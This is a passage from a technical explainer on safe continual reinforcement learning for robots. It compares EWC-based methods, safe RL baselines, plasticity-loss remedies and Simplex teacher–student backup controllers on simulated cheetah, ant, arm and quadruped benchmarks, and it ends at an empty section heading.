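Here π_k is the best policy found in condition k, ε is the tolerated loss of skill and d_k is the limit on expected violations per run. Suppose a healthy robot scored 2,500, ε is 200 and the limit is 25. While the robot learns to run without its back leg, its policy must still score at least 2,300 on the healthy body and have no more than 25 expected violations per run on either body.

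A robot with a missing leg cannot test how it would run with the leg attached. It has to rely on stored data or assume, as in the method below, that its policy still behaves as before if the important weights have barely changed.

There may also be no policy that meets all three conditions. For the cart from the first section, no single gain works with both correct and crossed wires. A policy can handle both only if its inputs show which wiring the cart has. Milder changes cause less conflict. When Coursey and colleagues changed only a robot's mass or friction, one policy could learn to handle every version, so they removed whole legs instead.

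### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to preserve old skills by making important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that mattered more. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2)·F_i·(θ_i − θ*_i)²,

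where L_new is the loss in the new condition, θ_i is a weight, θ*_i is its value at the end of the earlier condition and F_i is its importance. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the springs.

Suppose two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1, λ is 1, and training moves both by 0.5. The penalty is ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25 for the first weight and 0.0125 for the second. If L_new falls by 1 for each unit either weight moves, the first weight stops after moving 0.1 and the second after moving 10.

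The importance comes from a recording of the robot's actions:

F_i ≈ average of (∂ log p(action | state) / ∂θ_i)².

Here p is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. A weight is important if a small change in it would strongly affect that probability. The formula doesn't include reward or cost, so EWC protects the robot's behavior at the end of a phase, whether or not that behavior was safe.

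The estimate of each weight's importance is also rough. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), the most common way to calculate it in continual learning is cruder than an approximation that optimisation researchers had already advised against. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the estimate falls almost to zero when a classifier is very confident, which leaves crucial weights unprotected. For robot policies that draw each joint's torque from a bell curve, the estimate should instead rise as the curve narrows, because the probabilities become more sensitive to the weights. In their 2026 study, Coursey and colleagues estimated importance from only the last episode of each phase.

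Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games. The program could play several games with EWC but never learned to play more than one at a time without it. However, their network also had some separate weights for each game, whereas Coursey and colleagues' robots use the same weights in every condition.

### Two ways to add safety

Both of the safe methods that Coursey and colleagues propose combine EWC with PPO, one of the two algorithms in the previous section. Safe EWC subtracts the cost from the reward:

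new reward = r − β·C, with β = 5.

The cheetah, a two-legged runner, gets a reward at each step equal to its speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. Its speed limit is about 3.2 metres per second. Any higher speed has a cost of 1, which subtracts 5 from the reward. Ignoring the torque penalty, the reward is 3.2 at the limit but 4 − 5 = −1 at 4 metres per second. Breaking the limit gives a higher reward than staying at it only above 8.2 metres per second.

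The researchers also tried adding β·C to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. This gave much higher costs, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss. But the published results for this version match those of PPO with EWC alone to the last digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number that does not depend on the weights, so adding it to the loss does not change how training adjusts them. Subtracting it from the reward does change the training, because PPO makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

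Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward alone and changes the importance:

F_i ≈ average of (1/(c + 1))·(∂ log p(action | state) / ∂θ_i)²,

where c is the cost recorded with each action. An action with no cost counts fully, and one with a cost of 1 counts half. The idea is to let the robot forget what it did when it was unsafe and retain the rest. (The published pseudocode also subtracts the cost from the reward, but the text says that this method does not.)

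### The three benchmarks

The cheetah and the ant (the four-legged walker from the previous section) go through the same eight phases: healthy, back damaged, healthy, front damaged, back damaged, healthy, front damaged, healthy. The cheetah loses one leg at the damaged end and the ant loses two. Each phase lasts a million steps.

The ant's speed limit is about 2.6 metres per second. Each step above the limit counts as one violation, however large the excess, as in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the benchmark collection that the researchers modified. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) explains that these limits are half the top speed a robot reaches after a million steps of PPO training, so they do not represent a speed at which the robot would break.

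The robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, with two million steps for each task, and then repeat the sequence. A mug stands between the arm and its goal, in a random position that the arm can observe. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies on its side. The benchmark adapts *Continual World* (2021), whose main sequence has ten tasks. PPO and similar learners couldn't master most of those in the available time, even without the mug. The arm's goal changes between tasks, but its hardware stays intact.

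Coursey and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds. Three of the algorithms come from safe reinforcement learning:

- CPO (constrained policy optimization) restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the practical version satisfies this only approximately.
- PPO-Lag penalises cost, raising the penalty while the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.
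- CPPO-PID adjusts the same penalty using present, accumulated and changing error, like the feedback in the F-15.

They also tested ordinary PPO, PPO with EWC, and a version of PPO that takes half its training data from a replay buffer.

### Results for the cheetah and the ant

In these tables, forgetting is the drop in reward when a condition returns, as a share of the reward the robot had gained by learning in that condition. All figures are averages over the three conditions.

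| Cheetah | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

Safe EWC's total cost was about 95% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 22% lower. It also forgot much less than CPO. The cost totals are useful mainly for comparison, because they seem too small to count every violation. PPO's healthy cheetah averaged about 3.9 metres per second by the end of training, well over the limit, yet its total cost for a healthy phase was only about 20,000 over a million steps.

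Safe EWC's average cost was 103 lower than CPO's, but this advantage is less certain than it looks because the standard deviation of Safe EWC's cost was 452. On the healthy cheetah, Safe EWC was clearly safer, with a cost of 433 against CPO's 832. With the front leg missing, its average cost was 359 and CPO's was 39. In the 2025 study, the order was reversed for that leg, with 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO.

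It is also unclear how much EWC contributed. Adding it to PPO left the cheetah's forgetting at 0.242, and the researchers did not test the cost penalty without EWC. The 2025 study suggests that Safe EWC may forget less because it settles on a slower, more consistent gait. CPO's heavy forgetting may not be typical of safe methods, since CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO, and CPO builds on a different learning algorithm and used a wider network.

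Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison on a real KUKA robot arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The arm had to reach four targets in turn without turning its joints too far. Training for reward alone made it speed up, overshoot and hit the joint limits. Training for reward and safety fixed this, but the arm became worse at the targets it was not practising. Adding EWC made it almost equally good at all the targets, although it adapted more slowly after each switch. In a separate grasping task, the combined method raised the success rate from 20% to 60% and avoided collisions in the final tests.

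On the ant, Safe EWC had the lowest cost by a wide margin.

| Ant | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Forgetting was low partly because most of the methods were still learning to walk until near the end. If practice on a damaged body improves walking in general, the ant can score higher than before when its healthy body returns, which counts as negative forgetting. These gains can cancel out real losses in the average. Safe EWC gained 198 points on average when the healthy body returned but lost 783 when the front legs went missing again.

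### Slow robots look safe

A robot can stay under a speed limit by not moving. On the cheetah without its back leg, PPO with replay had the lowest cost of any method, at 25, but also the lowest reward, at 210. Coursey and colleagues attribute its low costs largely to its failure to learn.

Damage also lowered the cost by slowing the robot. PPO ignores the speed limit, yet its cost fell from about 20,000 on the healthy cheetah to 903 on the one missing its front leg. The average cost therefore mostly reflects the healthy robot and is a poor measure of how safely a method handles damage.

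The speed limit also doesn't account for the dangers that damage creates. A robot with a missing leg might fall or overload its other joints at a speed that was safe before. The formal definition allows the costs and limits to change with the condition, but the benchmarks keep the speed limit fixed.

### The coffee mug

An arm can also protect a mug by staying away from it.

| Arm | Success rate | Forgetting | Total cost |
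|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC never closed the drawer and closed the tap only 3% of the time, so it had little to forget. Almost all of its successes came from the button task, where it succeeded 39% of the time.

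Coursey and colleagues see these results as evidence of a conflict between safety and success. The scale of the penalties may explain part of this conflict. In 2025 they had chosen β = 5 for the running robots by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost. They used the same value for the arm, where a fallen mug incurs a cost of 90 per step instead of 1. Each of those steps therefore subtracts 450 from the reward.

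The limit for the other safe methods has a similar problem. The researchers set it at 25 because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees acceptable. However, they defined it as a limit on the total cost over time, so a mug that tilts by 25 degrees reaches the limit in a single step.

The button task also casts doubt on the conflict. PPO succeeded every time with a total cost of 4,296, although it was not trained to protect the mug. Safe EWC succeeded less often and had a cost of 42,172. Results varied widely between seeds, but in this task the arm that succeeded more often also disturbed the mug less.

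### Why violations jump when conditions change

All the methods broke the limits more often just after a change, even though the limits stayed the same. A robot that keeps its old commands can break a limit because the same command now has a different effect. Suppose a motor at half strength turns a command of 6 into a speed of 3 metres per second, just below a limit of 3.2. After a repair, the same command produces 6 metres per second. The learner detects the change only once the robot is speeding, and PPO then has to collect a batch of data before it can update the policy.

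Adjustable penalties can make this worse. If a damaged robot is too slow to reach the limit, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID lower their penalties. A repair then restores the robot's speed when the penalty is weakest.

With the arm, CPO's cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, the first time and again when the sequence repeated. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO had forgotten the safety constraint. The second jump is better evidence for this, because before the first, the arm had never learned to reach the button without hitting the mug. Safe EWC's cost didn't jump, although its total cost in the button task was higher than CPO's.

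A system could become more cautious before a change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, forecasts the size of the coming change, A, and compares it with C, a threshold based on earlier changes from which the learner recovered safely. If A/C is greater than 1, the system lowers the risk it will accept:

risk limit = normal limit − k·(A/C − 1).

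With a normal limit of 0.3 and k = 0.2, a change 1.5 times as large as C lowers the limit to 0.2. The system replaces any action above the limit with the least risky one available. In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, this method reduced violations shortly after traffic conditions changed. However, it needs a forecast, which isn't available when a robot's leg snaps without warning.

### Why protecting low-cost weights did not help

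Cost-Fisher EWC broke the limits about as often as PPO with EWC. This was almost inevitable on the running robots because the cost there is either 0 or 1, so the method would only halve the importances even for a robot that was always speeding. On the cheetah, that is equivalent to reducing λ from 12.9 to about 6.5. In 2025, Coursey and colleagues had tried values of λ from 0.5 to 100 and found that raising it did not reliably reduce forgetting.

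For the arm, the adjustment is much stronger, because an action taken with the mug on its side counts only 1/91 as much. The cost still barely changed. The method lets the weights behind unsafe actions change, but the reward still determines how they change, and it includes no penalty for cost.

Actions taken below the speed limit are also poor examples of safe behaviour. A cheetah robot accelerating from a standstill is still under the limit, so the method protects the weights that make it accelerate, even though they can later push it over the limit.

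### Soft and hard limits

The limits in these studies are soft because they apply to the expected cost. A robot could meet a limit of 25 violations per run by having none in nine runs and 250 in the tenth. That may be acceptable for speeding, but not for collisions with people. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, add that such limits are only meaningful if the recorded cost reflects the physical hazard.

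Safe EWC penalizes violations without using the limit d from the definition, so the robot will commit them whenever the extra reward is greater than the penalty.

A hard limit has to hold for every action. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a way to derive one from a soft limit. In the simplest version, the system divides the remaining allowance of violations by the number of steps left and blocks any action that would use up more than this share. With 25 violations allowed over 1,000 steps, the share starts at 0.025. Each violation counts as 1, so the rule blocks them all. But if the robot still has its full allowance with 25 steps left, the share has risen to 1, and the robot could speed until the end of the run. An allowance for the whole run therefore does not protect each step consistently.

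A system can also enforce a hard limit outside the learner. In Josifovski and colleagues' grasping task, the robot stopped when a joint came within 10 degrees of its mechanical limit. The policy could then make mistakes without forcing the joint against that limit, though halting this way would not keep a running robot from falling.

### Known change points

Coursey and colleagues supply the learner with the time of each change. EWC requires this because it saves the weights and their importances at the end of each phase. If a change goes undetected, training can overwrite the old weights before EWC saves them. After a false alarm, EWC protects a skill that the robot has only half learned. The 2025 study suggests that fault detection could supply the change points, which is plausible for changes as drastic as the leg removals. Gradual wear would be harder to detect.

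Kirkpatrick and colleagues' program inferred which Atari game it was playing, and giving it the game's identity improved its scores only modestly. However, Atari games look very different from one another, while a robot may have to move before a damaged joint becomes apparent.

Because the change points are known, the system could also use a simpler method and save a copy of the whole policy at each change. This would take little memory, since the cheetah's network is only 32 units wide. After the next change, the system could briefly try each saved copy, much as the hexapod tried its gaits, and continue training from the best one. Keeping the copies would prevent forgetting, but trying them could still be dangerous, since a policy trained for a damaged robot might drive a healthy one too fast. None of the eight algorithms works this way, so the studies do not show whether EWC is better than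 keeping the old policies.

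## Long sequences of changes: forgetting and lost ability to learn

The damaged and repaired robots of the previous section went through eight phases, but a machine in service for years may meet hundreds of changes. Its network can then lose old skills and also plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this loss of plasticity on the simulated four-legged ant. They changed the friction of its floor every 2 million steps, or about every 28 hours at 20 actions a second, and left the robot's body intact. They drew each new friction value at random from a range of 0.02 to 2, so grip could change up to a hundredfold.

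Trained with ordinary PPO, the ant walked well until the first change in friction, then did worse and worse. Even with friction held constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. A real robot taking 20 actions a second would reach that point within 12 days. Experiments with these robots typically stop at 3 million steps, which is too early to reveal the collapse.

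### Why a network stops learning

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs. In a common design, the unit outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the error. If a unit outputs zero for every input, small changes to its weights don't affect the error, so training stops changing them. In the constant-friction test, most of PPO's units became dormant.

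The weights of the remaining units kept growing. Large weights tend to make the error very sensitive to some weight changes and almost insensitive to others, so a step small enough to be stable in the sensitive directions makes little progress in the others.

The units also became more alike. One measure of their variety is the effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ·ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the units' total variation that lies along the kth independent direction. Four directions with equal shares give a rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the others 1% each, the rank is 1.2, and the layer does little more than a single unit could.

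Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, argue that these symptoms all reflect a loss of useful directions in which to change the weights. In a simplified network, the share of the error left along one direction after K training steps is

(1 − ηλ)^K,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction. With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, a curvature of 1 leaves 0.004% of the error, while a curvature of 0.01 leaves 90%. As training continues through many tasks, more directions become nearly flat, and a new task whose error lies along them cannot be learned in the time available. Prakash and colleagues penalised large weights and rewarded a high effective rank. Together, these terms preserved plasticity on the changing-friction ant and in three image-recognition tests. The rank term alone failed in all four.

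PPO's usual optimiser, Adam, adds another problem because it can make sudden large changes to weights. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The second average normally reacts much more slowly, so the first large gradient after a run of very small ones moves a weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate. At the rate Dohare and colleagues chose for both averages, the weight moves by only 0.1 times the learning rate. This setting slowed the ant's decline but did not stop it.

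### Resetting little-used units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a usefulness score for every unit:

u_new = 0.99·u + 0.01·|output|·(sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights).

From time to time it replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights, like those of a new network, and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the robot's actions. It can't be replaced for the next 10,000 updates. On the ant, the method replaced about one unit every 39 updates in a layer of 256.

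These resets, combined with a mild penalty on large weights, largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt. A weight penalty alone also prevented the decline, but it had to be ten times as strong, and it kept the ant from finding better gaits.

Longer tests exposed a weakness. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a similar ant for 400 million steps, or about 231 days at 20 actions a second, with a friction change every 20 million. They argue that replacing a whole unit at once can destabilise training, because the next layer suddenly loses an input. Their method instead moves weights part of the way:

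new weight = (1 − r)·old weight + r·random weight.

For the ant, r was at most 0.015 and fell towards zero for useful units. Outgoing weights shrank by the same fraction.

| Method | Peak return | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 8,034 | −1,921 |
| Shrinking all weights and adding noise | 7,812 | −341 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| Partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |

McCutcheon and colleagues counted a collapse when the return fell by at least 8,000 and stayed down for 4 million steps. Partial resets did not collapse in any of 15 runs. With the threshold lowered to 4,000, they still did not collapse, while every method that replaced whole units collapsed in more than 40% of runs. The tests did not include changes to the robot's body, so it is unknown whether the advantage holds after damage.

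### Is exploration the real cause?

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different explanation for why PPO loses its ability to learn. PPO draws each action from a bell curve centered on the action its network prefers. The width of the curve, σ, determines how much the robot explores, and PPO usually reduces it during training. They prove that, under certain conditions, gradients grow at least as fast as 1/σ and the sharpest curvature at least as fast as 1/σ². Cutting σ from 1 to 0.1 makes gradients about 10 times as large and the curvature 100 times as sharp, so updates that used to be safe can overshoot.

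They repeated the changing-friction test with 100 random seeds and found that σ collapsed along with the reward. They then recorded the values of σ during training with a weight penalty and made ordinary PPO follow them. This worked about as well as PPO with the penalty. When the trained policies ran without random noise, continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower than either of these two methods.

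Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can explain why the remedies work. That may be true of this benchmark, but Dohare and colleagues saw the same decline in image classifiers, which have no exploration noise. Even on the ant, a small σ causes two problems: it makes updates unstable and limits exploration. Lowering the learning rate in step with σ² prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods, because the robot had nearly stopped exploring.

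The researchers also locked the base joint of a simulated robot arm and continued training. Resetting σ to its initial value helped the arm adapt much faster. On a real arm, the resulting policy scored 0.045 over 50 targets, compared with −0.009 for the best policy without a reset and 0.1 for a perfect score. However, the retraining took place in simulation, and the physical test used only one policy per method. On a damaged machine in service, a larger σ makes commands more random when the machine's responses are least predictable.

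Other learners may fail for different reasons. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes the failure to fading gradients, the opposite of what Grieco and colleagues found in PPO. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC with noisy sensors and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder of three tasks, but in the most difficult settings the main problem was unstable estimates of future reward.

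### Protecting old skills can block new ones

A network that forgets a skill may still be able to relearn it, unlike one that has lost plasticity, which learns poorly even if it remembers everything. Dohare and colleagues report that the ant on the unchanging floor had both problems, since it lost a good gait and then could not recover it.

Resetting units with low usefulness scores does not prevent forgetting. The score reflects only recent activity, so a unit needed on ice may score low after a month on dry ground and be replaced.

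EWC, which ties important weights to their old values, has the opposite weakness. One version keeps a running total of each weight's importance:

F_total = γ·F_old + F_new.

If every condition gives a weight an importance of 10, the total approaches 10/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.9. A pull that moved the weight by 0.1 after one condition then moves it by only 0.01. Dormant units make this worse because training cannot move their weights, even though those weights have no importance and EWC leaves them free to change. New learning has to come from the active units, whose weights EWC holds in place.

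### Four ways to park a car

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle and colleagues trained a simulated car to park in spaces that were perpendicular to the road, at 25 degrees, at 50 degrees and parallel to it. PPO, SAC and Drama, which trains a PPO policy inside a learned model of the environment, spent 500,000 steps on each layout in turn. The researchers measured the share of attempts that succeeded and summarised PPO's results with two averages:

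backward transfer = success at the end − success just after learning the layout,

forward transfer = success before practising the layout − success of an untrained network.

PPO's backward transfer was −0.904, so it lost about 90 percentage points on earlier layouts. Its forward transfer was only 0.058.

PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first switch. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer held a million records, so by then the share from perpendicular parking had fallen from half to a quarter. When the layouts alternated at random, all three learners did about as well on each layout as when they trained on it alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four skills, and the order of training caused the forgetting.

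EWC improved PPO's backward transfer only to between −0.82 and −0.76. Making EWC's protection 20 times as strong left forgetting almost unchanged but reduced forward transfer from 0.067 to 0.031. Nolle and colleagues suggest that strong protection makes new layouts harder to learn. Forward transfer is only indirect evidence for this, because it measures success on a new layout before training on it begins.

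Parallel parking was difficult for every learner, even those that had not trained on earlier tasks. The researchers had chosen the reward and the training settings for perpendicular parking. The reward depended on the car's heading, so some cars had to turn around, although a car can face either way in a parallel space. PPO levelled off at about 60% success, and neither longer training nor new settings solved the problem. With a corrected reward, the car learned to stop beside the space. It parked reliably only after the researchers also changed the learning rate and used larger batches of data. A machine in service would have to make such changes itself, with no advance information about its next fault and no engineer to watch the recordings.

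Starting with parallel parking also lowered success on the later layouts. Four tasks are probably too few to cause the gradual loss of plasticity seen in the ant, so a bad starting point is a more likely explanation. The success rate is also a limited measure of safety, because crashing and running out of time count equally as failures.

### Separate policies and saved checkpoints

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) compared storing a policy for each condition with training one network continually. Agents learned five tasks in small grid worlds, such as fetching a key to open a door, and later returned to them. The most elaborate method stored up to 384 varied policies per task, briefly tested some of them on each new task, and continued training from the most promising one.

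| Method | Average success | Steps to regain a task | Stored data | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 59% | 6.6 million | None | 10 GB |
| One network with EWC | 49% | 5.6 million | 1.3 MB | 10 GB |
| One policy per task | 53% | 5.5 million | 3.2 MB | 10 GB |
| Many policies per task | 71% | 3.4 million | 140 MB | 53 GB |

The separately stored policies did not forget the tasks they had mastered, but each one started from scratch, which probably explains their lower average success. The same drawback appeared when Lillo and Cheney changed the floor friction under simulated walkers. On a two-legged walker, one continually trained network averaged 88% of a reference score, while separate policies averaged 48%. Walking on slippery and rough floors requires many of the same skills, which a policy that starts from scratch has to relearn.

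Separate policies suit faults that are distinct, known and likely to return, such as a loose connection that reverses a motor. Starting each new policy as a copy of an old one would preserve shared skills, but the best policy for the old task is not always the best one to copy. In 35.5% of Lillo and Cheney's task pairs, another competent policy did better on the new task after brief training.

Memory is rarely the obstacle. A policy with 100,000 weights takes about 0.4 MB. Twenty faults and all their pairs, each on five types of ground, make 1,050 conditions. Training a policy for each condition would be much harder than storing them all, which would take 420 MB. The original form of EWC would need twice as much memory, because it also stores the importance of each weight.

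Recognising the fault is harder still. Lillo and Cheney announce each change of task, so their results do not test this. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is right, switching policies pays off only when

p·(gain from the right policy) > (1 − p)·(loss from the wrong one).

If the wrong policy would do 20 times as much harm as the right one does good, the diagnosis must be more than 95% certain.

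Returning to a saved checkpoint requires less diagnosis when the learner itself has deteriorated, because the system needs to notice only that performance has fallen. On the unchanging floor, a copy of the ant's policy from step 3 million would have restored both the gait and the network's earlier ability to learn, provided the copy included σ and Adam's running averages. If it is safe to do so, briefly running the checkpoint can also help find the cause. If the old policy works well, the learner was at fault, but if it also fails, the machine or its surroundings have probably changed.

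An early checkpoint can also be a better starting point for new learning than a network that has already been trained through many changes. When Dohare and colleagues taught an image classifier 100 categories in groups of five, the continually trained network was at first more accurate than one retrained from scratch. Its advantage began to disappear after 40 categories, and by the end it was 5% less accurate.

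Stored policies and checkpoints do not suit conditions that drift without repeating. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a physical version of the ant whose feet wore fine dust off a fibreboard floor. The dust built up and gradually changed the friction, so there was no particular moment to switch policies, and the floor never returned to an earlier state.

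## A four-legged robot learning under a verified backup controller

Even a robot that learns new skills without losing its old ones may try something dangerous while it practises. Soft constraints, such as the speed penalties for the cheetah and the ant, make this less likely but don't rule it out. The Simplex architecture adds a simple backup controller, proved safe under stated assumptions, which takes over from an unproved, high-performance controller when the machine nears a limit. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software during operation.

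A monitor selects which controller to use, as the F-15's safety monitors did. The backup can be simple because it does not have to complete the mission. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and then pulls up. Some engineers hope to certify advanced controllers by thoroughly verifying only the backup, the monitor and the switch. This suits a learning controller because its weights keep changing after any approval.

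*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) also uses the interventions for training. It blocks any action that would, within one time step, put the system in a state from which the backup might not keep it safe, then uses that action as a training sample. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) applied Simplex to a real four-legged robot that learned as it walked. Their system, the SeC-Learning Machine, was followed by *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025). In both systems, the learner is called the "student" and the backup the "teacher".

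### When the teacher takes over

Engineers first choose a safety set, the states the robot may occupy. In Real-DRL it is

−c < C·s < c,

where s is the robot's state measured from its target, C picks out quantities such as speed and body height, and c lists their limits. The SeC-Learning Machine then fits an ellipsoid inside the safety set:

sᵀPs ≤ 1.

This ellipsoid is the safety envelope, and the matrix P determines its shape. If the state has two numbers and P = diag(4, 1), the left side is 4s₁² + s₂². The state (0.3, 0.5) gives 4 × 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.61. If the threshold is 0.6, the teacher takes over even though the robot is still inside the envelope.

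The matrices used in practice also account for the direction of motion. With Cao and colleagues' matrix for a pole balanced on a cart, a pole leaning 0.1 radians and falling outward at 0.5 radians per second scores 1.18, which is outside the envelope. The same pole swinging back at that speed scores 0.02. (Both figures assume that the cart is centred and at rest.)

Real-DRL has a simpler trigger. It multiplies every limit by a factor η, and the teacher takes over when any quantity reaches its reduced limit. If the limits are 0.5 and 1 and η is 0.6, the reduced limits are 0.3 and 0.6, so the state (0.3, 0.5) again brings in the teacher. The state (0.29, 0.59) does not, even though its ellipsoid value is 0.68. The ellipsoid trigger therefore activates earlier when several quantities are moderately off at once.

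The space between the reduced and the real limits is a buffer zone that allows for delays in sensing, computing, communication and the motors. For the simulated robot, calculating the teacher's response took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer and 150 on a Raspberry Pi 4, which is more than four control steps at 30 commands a second. The SeC-Learning Machine runs the teacher continuously in parallel with the student, so that a recent response is always available.

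A large command could still carry the robot across the buffer in one step. Real-DRL's proof assumes that the teacher starts exactly at the reduced limit. With Cao and colleagues' settings, their proof covers takeovers up to an ellipsoid value of about 0.73, so a jump from 0.55 to 0.8 would fall outside it. Neural Simplex avoids this problem by checking each action before the machine carries it out, but the check needs an accurate prediction of the action's effect.

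### What the teacher does

The teacher aims for a point between the robot's present state and its ideal one. If the robot is at s when the teacher takes over, the target is χ·s, with χ between 0 and 1 in Real-DRL. For the state (0.3, 0.5) and χ = 0.25, the target is (0.075, 0.125). The teacher's command is

a = F·e,

where e is the distance from this target. To choose F, the teacher uses a physical model of the robot:

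e(next) = A·e + B·a + h.

As in the F-15's model, A describes the robot's own motion and B describes the effect of its commands. The term h accounts for all errors in the model. A solver searches for an F that brings the robot towards the target while keeping its state and commands within their limits.

In the SeC-Learning Machine, the teacher keeps control for a fixed dwell time of 10 steps. This leaves the student more room for its next mistake and provides a run of safe actions to learn from. The proof gives the minimum dwell time. If the squared distance from the target shrinks at least by a factor β at each step, reducing it from D to δ takes at most

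ln(δ/D)/ln β

steps, rounded up. With β = 0.8, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 11 steps. Real-DRL has no fixed dwell time in its algorithm and returns control once the robot is back within the reduced limits.

### Turning interventions into training data

The student trains on stored experience, as SAC does, so it can learn from actions it did not choose. Each time the teacher acts, the system records the state, the teacher's action, the result and the reward. These records give the student examples of how to recover from a state near the limit.

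In Cao and colleagues' system, the student adds a learned command to a fixed one calculated from a physical model, and only the learned part needs correcting. If the teacher commands 5 and the fixed part would have been 3, the system stores the difference, 2, as the command the student should have added.

Such records are rare once the student becomes competent, and random sampling would seldom pick them. Real-DRL therefore keeps the teacher's records in a separate buffer and draws a share of each training batch from it:

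share = ρ₁·V(s) + ρ₂, up to a maximum of 1.

V(s) is the value of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety set, and it affects only the sampling. With ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, V(s) = 0.6 means three out of five samples come from the teacher. The robot therefore trains more on recoveries as it gets closer to a limit.

How much the sampling changes with danger depends on ρ₁ and ρ₂. For the cart-pole, ρ₁ was 10 and ρ₂ was 0.1, so the teacher's share rose from 10% at the centre to 100% at a value of only 0.09. For the simulated four-legged robot, ρ₁ was 0.01 and ρ₂ was 0.05, so the share stayed between 5% and 6% throughout the envelope and barely changed with the level of danger.

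### Tests on a simulated cart-pole

Cao and colleagues trained a student with randomly varied friction, then moved it to a simulated cart whose friction lay outside that range. They stopped the learning after two, three, four and five episodes and compared the results from the same starting positions. The system never left the safety envelope with the teacher, but it did with the original policy and with a student that learned without a teacher.

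In Real-DRL's cart-pole tests, the student learned from scratch while random disturbances affected its commands and the friction. When Mao and colleagues switched the teacher off in episode 5, the student already stayed within the limits from five starting states. By episode 50, or about 17 minutes of simulated time, the student stayed much closer to its target, and the teacher rarely intervened after that.

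They also tested the parts of the method separately. Without the teacher's records, the student learned more slowly and less steadily. To test the sampling rule, they limited unusual conditions to 10% of the training. When tested in those conditions without a teacher, the student trained with the rule stayed within the limits more reliably than the comparison student. The comparison student used a single buffer, so the result combines the effects of separate storage and of sampling by danger.

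### Tests on a simulated four-legged robot

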